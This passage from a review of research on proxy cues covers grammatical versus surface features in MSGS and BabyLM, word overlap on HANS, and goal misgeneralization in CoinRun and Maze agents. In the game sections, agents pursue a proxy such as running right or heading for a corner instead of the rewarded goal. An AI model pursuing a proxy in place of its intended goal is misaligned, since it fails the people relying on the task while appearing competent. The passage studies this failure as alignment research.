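Title case was the strongest proxy. The presence of "the" and the order of "the" and "a" were somewhat weaker. Only RoBERTa-base usually ignored the presence of "the" when the training data contained no disambiguating examples, even though that cue predicted every training label.

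Most models followed the grammatical feature rather than sentence length, even at a dose of zero and with little pretraining. *More Room for Language* (2024), a study of models pretrained with retrieved text, ran MSGS 20 times for each pair of features. It found that length was the hardest surface feature to detect and irregular verbs were the easiest grammatical feature. This fits the link Lovering and colleagues found between extractability and dose. A network can detect title case from almost any word in a sentence, but it can't tell how long the sentence is from any single word.

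### Detecting a feature and relying on it

Warstadt and colleagues mainly conclude that models can detect grammatical features with much less pretraining than they need to prefer them. Even the models pretrained on 1 million words could generally learn to identify irregular verbs and "-ing" main verbs when no other cue competed. Only RoBERTa-base, which had about 30,000 times as much pretraining text, consistently preferred grammatical cues without disambiguating examples. They think most of that extra text goes into teaching the model which features matter.

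*Mini Minds* (2023) describes a similar gap in two small language models, Bebeshka and Zlata. Both scored above 0.9 on every MSGS control task except the one on control constructions, and lower on the ambiguous tasks.

One reason to be careful with this conclusion is how Warstadt and colleagues chose the features. They dropped candidate grammatical features that their models could not detect in early trials. One of these, whether a sentence contains a pair of opposites such as "little" and "big", was a feature that only RoBERTa-base could learn. Features that take a lot of pretraining to detect were therefore less likely to make it into MSGS, so the finding that small models can detect grammatical features applies to the ones that remained.

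The other reason is that the control tasks supply thousands of unambiguous examples and measure only the network's final performance. More pretraining may keep making a feature easier to extract after the control score has stopped rising. The apparent growth in preference could then be partly growth in extractability, and MSGS alone can't separate the two. Measuring each feature's code length at each amount of pretraining would help.

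The dose falls whichever explanation is right. The grammatical rule and the surface rule are the same for every model, so any difference in dose between models must come from the models.

### Later scores on the same tasks

The largest reuse of MSGS was in the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to pretrain language models on roughly as much text as a child encounters. In 2023, entrants had either 10 million or 100 million words, and MSGS was a hidden test that the organizers revealed two weeks before the deadline. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) reports on 162 submitted models. The challenge used six of the 20 pairs, combining three grammatical features with the surface features "contains 'the'" and "'the' before 'a'". It included no disambiguating examples, so it can test the pattern only in their absence.

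Most of the detailed scores in the report were negative, as the 2020 results would predict for so little text. The two comparison models with far more pretraining did not do much better. RoBERTa-base averaged −0.37, and Llama 2, a 70-billion-parameter model that Meta had pretrained on 2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), averaged −0.24. Llama 2's average is a poor guide to any particular pair, because its scores ranged from 0.93 when control constructions competed with the presence of "the" to −0.96 when "-ing" main verbs competed with the order of "the" and "a".

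RoBERTa-base's negative average conflicts with the 2020 result, but less than it first appears to. The model still followed the grammatical feature in two of the three tasks where the proxy was the presence of "the", but scored −0.95 in the third. The challenge also lowered the average by leaving out sentence length, the proxy that models most readily ignore, though leaving out title case raised it.

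These scores vary widely between fine-tuning runs. ELC-BERT, which won the challenge for both amounts of text, is a BERT-like model with learned weights that set how much each layer draws on every earlier layer. Its official score was 0.71 on the pairing of "-ing" main verbs with the presence of "the". *Not all layers are equally as important* (Charpentier and Samuel, 2023) reports nine fine-tuning runs with different random seeds and learning rates, which averaged −0.01 with a standard deviation of 0.88. Since scores range from −1 to 1, a standard deviation that large around an average near zero means that most runs ended up close to one extreme or the other, so the same pretrained model could learn either rule, depending on the seed and the learning rate.

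Samuel (2023), in *Mean BERTs make erratic language teachers*, also reran MSGS, with 15 runs per task. Samuel criticized the official evaluation for ignoring this variation and for using the same data for validation and testing. The next table compares the official averages with those from these two sets of repeated runs. BootBERT is Samuel's entry, and OPT is a baseline from the organizers.

| Model | Words of pretraining text | Official average | Average over repeated runs |
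|---|---|---|---|
| ELC-BERT | 100 million | 0.10 | −0.26 |
| BootBERT | 100 million | −0.22 | −0.68 |
| OPT | 100 million | −0.39 | −0.44 |
| ELC-BERT | 10 million | −0.01 | −0.45 |
| OPT | 10 million | −0.45 | −0.64 |

The official average is higher in every row, and for the three competition entries the gap is at least 0.36. Differences in fine-tuning settings may explain some of this. Entrants could adjust those settings and upload several sets of results before choosing one, so the official scores may also reflect lucky runs. The figures from repeated runs are more reliable. The challenge's headline table gives even higher MSGS scores, such as 0.47 for ELC-BERT, but those appear to include the control tasks, on which nearly every model does well.

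In the repeated runs, pretraining on ten times as much text had little effect. From 10 million to 100 million words, Samuel's average rose from −0.64 to −0.44 for OPT, from −0.68 to −0.57 for T5 and from −0.77 to −0.68 for BootBERT. It hardly changed for RoBERTa or LTG-BERT, the design that ELC-BERT and BootBERT build on. This agrees with the 2020 experiment, in which the models pretrained on 10 million and 100 million words flipped within the same range of doses.

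Network design made more difference. Among models pretrained on 100 million words, the averages ranged from −0.68 for BootBERT to −0.13 for a variant of ELC-BERT that Charpentier and Samuel tested. Pretraining word count is therefore a poor guide to a model's preference unless the models being compared share the same design.

Some of these averages include models that could not detect the features reliably. OPT trained on 100 million words averaged only 0.14 on the control for the presence of "the" and 0.36 on the control for adjectives. Its slightly positive score of 0.11 when those two features conflicted may mean only that it couldn't detect the proxy. The 0.7 rule that Warstadt and colleagues used in 2020 would have excluded most such results.

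*Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) and *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) do not list MSGS among the tests for later rounds of the challenge. The BabyLM scores were all measured at a dose of zero disambiguating examples, so they can't confirm or correct the doses at which models switched from surface to grammatical cues in 2020. Those doses appear to rest on the original 3,471 runs, which used models of at most 125 million parameters.

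## Word overlap in natural language inference

In the experiments so far, researchers generated the disambiguating sentences themselves and knew exactly how many there were. Ordinary training data can also contain examples that contradict a proxy. The best-documented case comes from natural language inference, a task in which a network reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). Much of this research uses MNLI, a training set of 392,702 sentence pairs with hypotheses written by paid online workers.

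"The lawyer and the doctor followed the judge" entails "The lawyer followed the judge". But "The lawyer followed the judge" does not entail "The judge followed the lawyer", even though both sentences have the same words. A network that answers "entailment" whenever the premise contains every word of the hypothesis gets the first pair right and the second wrong. That rule is the proxy cue. The intended cue is the meaning of the sentences, which depends on who did what to whom.

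McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a test set called HANS to find out whether a network relies on word overlap or on what the sentences mean. It has 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates. In every pair, the premise contains all the words of the hypothesis, but only half the pairs are entailments. A third of the pairs test word overlap in general. The rest test two special cases, in which the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise ("The doctor near the lawyer danced" and "The lawyer danced") or a complete clause of it ("If the lawyer slept, the judge ran" and "The lawyer slept").

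BERT, trained on MNLI, got 84 percent of the MNLI test right. In each of the three parts of HANS, it got at least 95 percent of the entailed pairs right, but only 16, 4 and 16 percent of the non-entailed pairs. It was wrong every time the hypothesis swapped subject and object. Three linguists averaged 97 percent on a sample of HANS, so the questions have clear answers. These scores and the other figures from 2019 and 2020 are out of date, since later models do much better.

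### Counterexamples already in the training data

McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 MNLI training pairs with complete word overlap that are entailments and 261 that are not. Nearly 11 percent of these pairs are therefore disambiguating examples. That share looks large next to the 1 percent or less at which most of Warstadt and colleagues' models stopped relying on a surface cue.

As a share of the whole training set, though, 261 pairs are only 0.07 percent, which is below the range in which even the models pretrained on a billion words switched. Neither share is fully comparable to those in the earlier experiments, because the proxy there predicted a label for every training sentence, while here it applies to very few. Zhang and Pavlick (2025) recounted the entailed pairs in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* and found that just 1.6 percent had complete overlap. BERT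 must have learned a good deal besides the overlap rule to reach 84 percent on MNLI.

Researchers have also counted different numbers of counterexamples, probably because they matched words in different ways. Zhang and Pavlick found 241, while *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) reports 727.

### A few hundred added sentences

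McCoy and colleagues first tried a very large number of examples. They added 30,000 new pairs built from the same templates as HANS to the training set. About half were disambiguating, and these made up roughly 3.5 percent of the enlarged set. BERT then scored 100 percent on every part of HANS, and its accuracy on MNLI rose slightly, from 84.1 to 84.4 percent. They did not determine how many examples were needed.

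Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020), in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, used far fewer examples. Their most effective method paired a hypothesis from MNLI, such as "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos", with a copy that swaps the subject and object, "16 El Grecos contain this small collection", and labeled the pair as not entailed. They added 101, 405 or 1,215 of these pairs to MNLI and trained BERT 15 times at each size, with 100 runs on plain MNLI for comparison. The table gives the accuracy in percent on the general overlap part of HANS, with doses calculated from the full 392,702 MNLI pairs.

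| Kind of test pair | None added | 101 (0.03%) | 405 (0.10%) | 1,215 (0.31%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Not entailed, all kinds** | 28 | 46 | 71 | 73 |
| Subject and object swapped | 19 | 53 | 100 | 100 |
| Premise has a prepositional phrase | 41 | 61 | 81 | 89 |
| Premise has a relative clause | 33 | 53 | 77 | 83 |
| Premise has two nouns joined by "and" | 45 | 59 | 69 | 81 |
| Premise is passive | 1 | 4 | 29 | 13 |
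| **Entailed, all kinds** | 96 | 93 | 77 | 77 |

With 405 added pairs, BERT handled swapped subjects and objects perfectly, and tripling the number made little further difference. Accuracy on MNLI stayed at 84 percent.

The rise from 28 to 71 percent overstates the improvement, because accuracy on the entailed pairs fell from 96 to 77 percent. BERT's average accuracy across the two kinds of pairs rose from 62 to 74 percent. It partly learned to answer "not entailed" more often whenever the words overlap, much as Jha and colleagues' number-sequence networks adjusted their answers at low doses of disambiguating examples without learning the intended cue.

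### Why the natural counterexamples did less

BERT had 28 percent accuracy after training on MNLI, which contains 261 counterexamples to the overlap rule. Adding 101 constructed counterexamples raised its accuracy to 46 percent. One reason may be that a network can fit many of MNLI's counterexamples using other cues. McCoy and colleagues found that 133 of the 261 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, like "I don't care" and "I care". A network can fit these by learning that a dropped negation signals contradiction, without changing its overlap rule.

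Some evidence suggests that BERT does use negation in this way. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, used a language model to remove surface features from MNLI pairs without changing how the two sentences relate, then checked whether a classifier's prediction changed. BERT relied on both overlap and negation, while RoBERTa did not rely on the features linked to the contradiction label. But negation can't be the whole explanation, because it still leaves 128 natural counterexamples, more than Min and colleagues' smallest dose.

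The remaining examples have little in common. One pairs "A subcategory of accuracy is consistency" with "Accuracy is a subcategory of consistency". In another, the hypothesis is the last clause of a long sentence about a magazine column on education reform. A network may need more examples when each one contradicts the proxy in a different way. Wrong labels are a less convincing explanation, since the constructed pairs also had wrong labels. Min and colleagues labeled every swap as not entailed, although if the buyer met the seller, the seller very likely met the buyer.

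The two sentences in each constructed pair also differ almost only in who does what, which isolates the relevant contrast. Min and colleagues tried a version in which the swapped sentence follows the original MNLI premise, so that the wording differs as well. With 405 pairs, accuracy on the non-entailed pairs was 40 percent, compared with 71 percent for the better method and 19 percent for scrambled sentences with random labels. This suggests that isolating the contrast helps, but it isn't a clean test, because a pair that keeps the original premise often lacks complete overlap and then doesn't contradict the proxy.

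Constructed examples have to target the proxy. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) reports that models got less than 10 percent of the non-entailed HANS pairs right after training on examples that people had edited to change the label without targeting word overlap.

### Longer training on the same data

The natural counterexamples did have an effect. Tu and colleagues removed non-entailed MNLI pairs from the training data, starting with those with the most overlap. Accuracy on HANS fell, and by the time they had removed 6.4 percent, most pretrained models were close to chance. Removing the same number of random pairs did not cause a similar drop. Non-entailed pairs with complete overlap make up less than 0.2 percent of MNLI even by their count, so the models must have been learning from pairs with partial overlap as well. The number of natural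 counterexamples that affected the models is therefore much larger than 261, but the exact number is unknown.

The natural examples needed longer training. Min and colleagues trained BERT for three epochs, or passes through the training data. Tu and colleagues trained it for 20 and found that accuracy on MNLI leveled off after about three epochs, while accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. The version of BERT they kept scored 76 percent on the general overlap part of HANS, counting entailed and non-entailed pairs together. Min and colleagues got about the same score with three epochs and 405 constructed pairs.

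*Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* (Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar, 2022) makes a similar comparison across models. The table gives median accuracy in percent on the same part of HANS after training on MNLI alone.

| Model | Not entailed, 1 epoch | Not entailed, 6 epochs | Entailed, 1 epoch | Entailed, 6 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 3.6 | 43.5 | 97.3 | 62.0 |
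| BERT-large | 27.6 | 68.0 | 91.1 | 82.6 |
| RoBERTa-base | 9.7 | 76.8 | 99.4 | 98.0 |
| RoBERTa-large | 81.4 | 92.4 | 99.8 | 99.6 |

After six epochs, BERT-base labeled 62 percent of the entailed pairs and 56.5 percent of the non-entailed pairs as entailment, so it had mostly stopped using overlap but had not learned what to use instead. RoBERTa-base, which is about the same size but was pretrained on far more text, learned to distinguish the two kinds of pairs from the same data. This agrees with what Warstadt and colleagues found when they varied the amount of pretraining. It also means that the number of disambiguating examples a model appears to need, when measured after a fixed number of epochs, depends partly on how many epochs the experimenter chose.

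Giving the informative natural examples more weight also helps. In *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* (2019), BERT reached 70.5 percent on HANS after further training on 63,390 MNLI pairs that a simple bag-of-words model found hard to learn. Further training on the same number of random pairs made almost no difference. Ravuru and Srivastava retrained models on natural examples balanced by surface feature and label, and gained up to 12.6 percentage points.

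The same share of natural counterexamples can be adequate for one task and too small for another. Tu and colleagues also studied a dataset of question pairs, where the network must decide whether two questions mean the same thing. "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?" have the same words but different meanings. The dataset has 247 such counterexamples among 364,000 pairs. RoBERTa-base scored 74 percent on HANS but only 43 percent on a test of this kind.

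Training models directly on the two tests showed how hard each distinction was to learn. All the models soon reached 100 percent on HANS but struggled to reach 90 percent on the question pairs, even with all 11,990 training examples. The question pairs are longer and have more complicated grammar, so this fits the idea that a network needs more disambiguating examples when the intended cue is harder to learn. HANS is also unusually easy to learn once a network has seen its templates.

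### The intended cue or a patch

That ease makes a perfect score hard to interpret. *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (2019) recommends training a model on a few examples from a difficult test set. If the model then does well on the rest of the set, the original training data probably lacked variety. If it doesn't, the model has a weakness. But a network can also do well on the rest by learning a correction that works only for the kinds of sentence it was shown.

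McCoy and colleagues tested for this by leaving out six of HANS's thirty sentence types at a time, adding the other 24 to MNLI, and testing on the six. Compared with training on MNLI alone, this raised BERT's average accuracy on the omitted non-entailed types from 12 to 56 percent, but lowered it on the omitted entailed types from 98 to 73 percent. Transfer was excellent for sentences like "The tourists said that the lawyer saw the banker", which does not entail "The lawyer saw the banker". Accuracy on this omitted type rose from 22 to 98 percent.

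Other results suggest that BERT learned only a narrow fix. When the added data included passive premises only in non-entailed pairs, BERT went from accepting every entailed passive pair to rejecting every one. It had apparently learned that a passive premise means "not entailed". So even thousands of disambiguating examples can replace one proxy with another if they share some other feature.

McCoy and colleagues also tested comparisons such as "the cat is not more nasty than the dog", which HANS does not contain. After training on all the added HANS-like examples, accuracy on non-entailed comparisons rose from 28 to 73 percent for short sentences, but only from 26 to 33 percent for long ones.

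Min and colleagues' pairs generalized better, given how few there were. They contained only subject-object swaps, yet accuracy also rose sharply on sentences with prepositional phrases, relative clauses and nouns joined by "and". Min and colleagues conclude that BERT already represented subjects and objects and needed only a little extra training to use them for the task. If BERT had to learn each sentence type from scratch, a few hundred swaps should not have helped with the others.

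BERT could have learned to discount overlap when the word order changes, a cruder rule that explains part of the same pattern. In the four sentence types from the table that improved most, a noun that comes after the verb in the premise comes before it in the hypothesis. In the passive pairs that BERT kept getting wrong, such as "The senators were helped by the managers" and "The senators helped the managers", the nouns stay in the same order. With 1,215 added pairs, BERT labeled 87 percent of the false passive pairs and only 67 percent of the true ones as entailed, which is worse than guessing. Where the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise, the word order never changes, and accuracy on the non-entailed pairs rose only from 5 to 23 percent on average.

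BERT can't have been using word order alone, or it would have rejected all the true passive pairs. Word order also can't explain why accuracy rose from 2 to 50 percent on one of the unbroken-stretch types, with pairs like "The managers heard the secretary resigned" and "The managers heard the secretary". BERT most likely learned some of each. The result from a mixed set of 405 pairs supports this. Roughly half were swaps and the rest were passive rewrites, some of them entailed despite the changed order. Accuracy on the non-entailed pairs was 64 percent, a little lower than with swaps alone, but on the entailed pairs it was 92 percent instead of 77. The same number of examples worked better when some of them contradicted the most obvious replacement rule.

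### Larger and newer models

Some larger models trained on ordinary inference data have largely solved the general overlap part of HANS. *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (2023) reports scores of 98.5 percent for DeBERTa-v3-base, trained on MNLI, and 99.0 percent for T5-11B, trained on SNLI, an older dataset of the same kind. Both scores come from a list of the models that did best on an unfamiliar test compared with a familiar one, so they aren't typical. *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (2023) cites an experiment in which RoBERTa and the much larger GPT-3 did about equally well on HANS after training on MNLI, which suggests size alone may not be enough.

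A larger model can still adopt the proxy if nothing in the data contradicts it. Zhang and Pavlick took versions of Llama-2-7B, which has about 60 times as many parameters as BERT-base, and trained them further on up to 73,080 generated pairs. Most of these versions had already been trained on MNLI. In one condition, every entailed pair had complete overlap and no other pair did. Accuracy on the non-entailed overlap pairs in HANS dropped toward zero as training went on.

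Models that follow instructions can attempt the task without any training on it. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (Min, Yang and Wein, 2025), GPT-4o scored 82 percent on HANS with no examples in the prompt, while BERT-base trained on MNLI scored 52 percent. Adding five examples to the prompt made little difference to GPT-4o's overall performance, but they were drawn at random from the training data rather than chosen to contradict the overlap rule. GPT-4o may also have seen disambiguating examples in pretraining, including HANS itself, which has been public since 2019, so its score without examples in the prompt doesn't show that it needs none.

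## Randomized coins and cheese in Procgen games

MNLI's counterexamples are hard to count because nobody added them deliberately. In a game, the experimenter can choose how many levels separate the two cues, but what the agent experiences in those levels depends on how it plays. If the coin is on a ledge the agent never visits, the agent never gets the reward that would teach it to go there.

Langosco and colleagues tested how much disambiguating training data it takes to move an agent off a proxy cue in two games from Procgen, a collection of arcade-style games. A program generates the levels, so an agent can't succeed by memorizing a few of them. In CoinRun, the researchers varied how often the coin was in a random place. In Maze, where the agent is a mouse looking for cheese, they varied how far the cheese could be from one corner. Randomizing the coin's position a small fraction of the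 time had a large effect in CoinRun, but the mouse kept relying on the corner until the cheese could appear in a large part of the maze.

### A few percent of random coins

Each agent saw only the pixels on the screen and trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. Collecting the coin earned 10 points and ended the level. The researchers put the coin in a random reachable place in a chosen share of the training levels and at the far right in the rest. They then tested every agent on levels with randomly placed coins.

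*Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the same paper, lists doses of 0, 2, 3, 6 and 11 percent. The scale of the final plot runs to 20 percent. Both versions plot the failure rates without giving the numbers, so the results can only be stated roughly.

If each level keeps its coin in one place, randomizing the coin in 2 percent of levels affects about 2,000 levels. Training lasts 200 million steps, an average of 2,000 per level, and a game lasts at most 1,000 steps, so the agent plays each level at least twice on average. It therefore plays at least 4,000 games with a randomly placed coin, and many more if it usually finishes quickly.

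The plots separate capability failures, in which the agent dies or gets stuck, from goal misgeneralization, in which it keeps its skills but pursues the proxy and runs past the coin. Goal misgeneralization was consistent across ten random seeds when training included no randomly placed coins, and it became less common as more were included.

jbkjr and Langosco (2021), in *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, presented the first version of the plot on the forum LessWrong. A commenter, adamShimi, read it as showing that a dose of 2 percent cut goal misgeneralization to a third of its original rate. The final caption describes goal generalization at 2 percent as "greatly improved" and adds that more randomization helps. That is a fair description, but the plot doesn't support the stronger claim that 2 percent prevents goal misgeneralization. If a third of the failures remain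 and higher doses reduce them further, 2 percent has not prevented them.

Also, 2 percent isn't a precise threshold, because the researchers didn't set a criterion for success and listed no dose between 0 and 2 percent.

### What the failure rates leave out

In the first version of the plot, capability failures became more common as the dose increased. Each test level had one of three outcomes: the agent got the coin, ran past it to the end, or failed before doing either. Goal misgeneralization could therefore fall by more than coin collection rose. Suppose goal misgeneralization fell from 60 to 20 percent of levels while capability failures rose from 5 to 15 percent. The agent would then get the coin in 65 percent of levels instead of 35, a gain of 30 points, although goal misgeneralization fell by 40.

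adamShimi suggested that a small dose might teach the agent that it has to do something more complicated than run right before it is able to do it. An agent that turns back for a coin may also meet obstacles that an agent running straight ahead avoids. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

For the final version, Langosco and colleagues counted capability failures on levels like those in training, where the coin is usually at the end. This is a cleaner test of whether the agent can still play the game. But the two curves now come from different sets of levels, so readers can no longer add them to find how often the agent gets a randomly placed coin.

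The final plot also shows the failure rate of the invisible-coin baseline. Even at a dose of zero, the trained agents failed somewhat less often than this baseline. Apparently a visible coin influenced them a little, although they usually ran past it.

*Goal Misgeneralization* reports the same check on a different kind of agent, also trained with the coin always at the end of the level. That agent earned nearly the same average reward whether or not the coin was visible, so the slight attraction to the coin may depend on the training algorithm or the network.

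### Random coins that the agent collects by accident

An agent can collect the coin by accident in many levels. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a *CoinRun* agent for the same 200 million steps on 100,000 levels with the coin at the far right, then tested it on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It got the coin in 59.13 percent of them. From this figure alone, one might conclude that the agent pursued the coin more often than not.

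A simple program that moves right and jumps at random got the coin in 55.50 percent of levels. The trained agent did 3.63 percentage points better, which could come entirely from its skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. Its behavior supports this explanation. In one level, it jumped up and down against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin in plain view behind it.

The invisible-coin baseline handles this problem better, because the agent avoids obstacles equally well with and without a visible coin. The simple program also dies at a different rate from the trained agent. Armstrong and colleagues note that their score is quite different from the one Langosco and colleagues plotted, and that one of that paper's authors confirmed that it used a different baseline. The 59 percent is therefore a guide to the size of the effect, and it may not apply exactly to the original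 experiment.

The trained agent missed the coin in about 41 percent of the randomized levels, and some of those misses were deaths unrelated to its goal. So following the proxy made the agent miss the coin in at most about 41 percent of those levels.

In the same paper, Armstrong and colleagues used their own proprietary algorithm, ACE, to let another agent explore 50 randomized levels without reward. ACE then produced two candidate goals, getting the coin and going to the far right, and a person could pick the correct one by comparing two images. After further training on that goal, the agent got the coin in 71.70 percent of test levels, 12.57 points more than the ordinary agent. So in at least about 13 percent of randomized levels, pursuing the coin succeeded where ignoring it had failed.

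| | Share of randomized levels | At a dose of 2 percent: share of all levels | At a dose of 2 percent: number out of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All randomized levels | 100% | 2% | 2,000 |
| Levels where the ordinary agent missed the coin | 41% | 0.8% | 820 |
| Extra levels in which the ACE agent got the coin | 13% | 0.25% | 250 |

By this rough calculation, the dose that greatly improved the agents in CoinRun included between 250 and 820 levels that counted against the proxy. An agent that ignored the coin would have lost less than 1 percent of its reward on average. ACE is an alternative to adding such levels, since one answer from a person settled which goal was correct. But the algorithm still needed levels in which the goals differed, and other researchers can't easily check how it found the two candidate goals because it is proprietary.

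### How so few levels could matter

The average loss of reward probably understates how much an agent can learn from a missed coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization*'s version of the game, an agent that runs past the coin stays at the end of the level until time runs out and gets no reward, according to *coinrun videos*, the project's page of recordings. If an ordinary level takes 100 steps, a level with a missed coin takes the full 1,000, and the agent misses the coin in eight of every 1,000 levels, those eight levels take up about 7 percent of its training steps. The dose of disambiguating examples in Langosco and colleagues' experiment was therefore several times larger in steps than in levels, if their levels worked the same way.

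The agent can also learn from levels where it collects the coin by accident. A PPO agent has an actor, which chooses moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. Training uses this estimate to determine whether a move turned out better or worse than predicted. When the agent collects a coin in the middle of a level, even by accident, it gets a reward where a critic trained only on ordinary levels would not predict one.

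Koch and colleagues studied the critic of an agent trained without randomly placed coins, using 950 images from different stages of the game. The critic's value estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no detectable difference. They then made the end wall permeable. The agent went straight through all 114 times it reached the wall, even though in a typical run the critic's estimate was highest just before it. The actor had therefore learned to move right rather than to stop at the wall the critic had learned to value.

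A randomly placed coin can therefore correct the critic without penalizing the actor, so a level can push the agent toward the intended cue even when following the proxy still earns the reward. Counting only the levels where the agent missed the coin underestimates the number of useful levels, and counting every randomized level probably overestimates it. The experiment doesn't show how much each kind of level contributed.

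A small dose would also be easier to explain if the network already recognized coins and only had to learn that they matter. The evidence on this is unclear. Earlier researchers had found a feature that responded to coins in a network trained on ordinary CoinRun levels. When jbkjr and Langosco examined the same network with the coin in a random place, coins appeared under several features, mixed with buzzsaws or colored ground, and generally no longer raised the critic's estimate. Jacob Hilton commented on their post that the network had been trained on the original CoinRun but the new images came from the slightly different Procgen version, so the network may have reacted to that change as well as to the coin's position.

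### Cheese in a growing corner

The Maze experiment varied the size of the region where the cheese could appear during training. The original game puts the cheese anywhere in the maze. Langosco and colleagues first trained the mouse with the cheese only in the upper right corner. When they tested it with cheese in random places, the mouse went to that corner instead of the cheese.

Langosco and colleagues then trained agents with the cheese placed randomly within a region around the corner. They varied the region's size from 1 to 16, but don't state the unit. As the region grew, the agents earned more reward in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, but the agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. Langosco and colleagues found this somewhat surprising, because the corner no longer predicted the cheese's position perfectly.

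This is less surprising if the proxy can change along with the training data. Once the cheese can be in several places near the corner, "go to the corner" sometimes fails. But "go to the upper right and look for the cheese there" earns full reward in every training maze, so adding more mazes with cheese in the same region would not contradict it. That rule still fails whenever the cheese is in the lower left.

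Randomizing the whole position in a few percent of levels has a different effect, because those levels cover the entire range of positions the agent will face in the test. The other levels still agree perfectly with the original proxy, but with enough randomized examples, no rule based on one part of the level can earn full reward. Disagreement with the proxy becomes more frequent as the share of randomized levels grows and more varied as the placement region widens. The table compares the experiments, including the one in which *Goal Misgeneralization* varied the coin's range.

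| | CoinRun, share of levels | Maze, size of region | CoinRun, range of positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| What varied | How often the coin was in a random place | Size of the corner region containing the cheese | How far from the end the coin could be |
| Training levels | 100,000 | 100,000 | About 100 million |
| Test positions absent from training | None once the dose is above zero | All those outside the region | All those outside the range |
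| Reported result | Large improvement at 2% | Location remained a proxy until the region was quite large | The last 20% of the level was enough for coins anywhere |

For the last experiment, the researchers chose the coin's horizontal position in steps of a tenth of the level's length, then lowered the coin onto the first solid surface. They averaged results over ten random seeds, with 1,000 test games per seed. Agents trained with the coin only at the end of the level mostly ignored it elsewhere, which confirms the original finding with a different algorithm. Agents trained with coins in the rightmost 20 percent of the level went for the coin wherever it was.

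If that 20 percent range includes both ends, the coin was at 80, 90 or 100 percent of the level's length, so it was away from the end in two thirds of the levels. That share is more than thirty times the 2 percent in Langosco and colleagues' experiment. The result is notable because the agents handled coins in the first 80 percent of the level without ever having seen one there.

### Why a narrow range worked for coins but not for cheese

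The layout of the games probably explains much of the difference. In CoinRun, every coin lies between the character's starting point and the end of the level. An agent trained on coins in the last fifth of the level can learn to run right and go for the coin when it appears, which also works when the coin appears earlier. The screen also scrolls with the character, so a coin looks much the same in any part of the level.

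The network is shown the maze from above, so cheese in the lower left appears in a part of the image where cheese never appeared during training. Reaching it can also require a route that training never rewarded. The game builds its mazes with Kruskal's algorithm, which leaves only one route between any two places, so a mouse heading to the upper right will not come across cheese on another branch.

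The sizes may not be comparable either. A fifth of a CoinRun level contains a fifth of the coin's possible horizontal positions. If the region in the maze is a square measured by its side length, one that spans a fifth of the maze's width covers only 4 percent of its area. It would need to span about 45 percent of the width to cover a fifth of the area. Measuring the region by side length instead of area could account for some of the apparently greater resistance to the dose.

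Differences between the agents could also explain the result. The CoinRun agents in *Goal Misgeneralization* learned with V-MPO, had an LSTM memory, and trained on about a thousand times as many levels as the mouse. With more levels, an agent has less opportunity to memorize particular layouts. Memory could also help it search for a coin that is no longer on the screen. Neither research team trained the same agent with the same kind of dose in both games, so their results can't separate the effect of the game from the effect of the agent.

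How often the goal and the proxy cue disagree in training is a less likely explanation. In the maze, as in the CoinRun experiment with a range of positions, even a small region moves the goal from its original position in a large share of the training levels. If frequent disagreement were enough, the mouse should have learned to follow the cheese with a small region too, so the variety of positions evidently mattered as well.

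adamShimi suggested that an agent might need fewer well-chosen examples when the proxy and the intended goal are closer in complexity. He thought "go to the upper right corner" was a more complex goal than "move right", which would imply that the maze needs less randomization than CoinRun. He also noted that CoinRun seemed to have a large gap in complexity and yet needed very few examples. Comparing the two experiments doesn't test his suggestion, because the maze experiment varied the size of the region and the CoinRun experiment varied the share of levels. Lovering and colleagues used code length to measure the complexity of text features, but neither of these experiments measured the complexity of the goals.

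A fairer comparison would vary the share of fully random levels in both games. Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied that share in simpler gridworld mazes, including values below 2 percent.

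## Rare distinguishing levels in gridworld mazes

Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained a mouse to move through mazes on a 13 by 13 grid. They varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001 to 10 percent, and also tried 0 and 100 percent. In two of their three games, the mouse kept following the proxy until the share reached about 10 percent. In the third, about 1 percent was enough. Much smaller shares worked when an algorithm chose the training levels, because distinguishing levels then made up far more of the mouse's training than their nominal share.

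### Three games and their proxies

All three games are simplified versions of ones from Langosco and colleagues.

| Game | Rewarded goal | Proxy | Other levels | Distinguishing levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Go to the top left corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese anywhere |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese on the dish | Cheese and dish placed independently |
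| Keys and Chests | Open chests, using up one key for each | Collect keys as well as open chests | 3 keys and 10 chests | 10 keys and 3 chests |

In Keys and Chests, keys have no value of their own. When keys are scarce, a mouse that grabs every key does well because it can use them all. With ten keys and three chests, the same mouse takes long detours for keys it will never use.

The network receives a stack of yes-or-no grids, usually one for each kind of object, instead of a picture. In Cheese on a Dish, one grid marks the cheese and six identical grids mark the dish. Abdel Sadek and colleagues added the extra dish grids to bias the network toward the dish. With only one grid each, the two objects would be interchangeable to the network.

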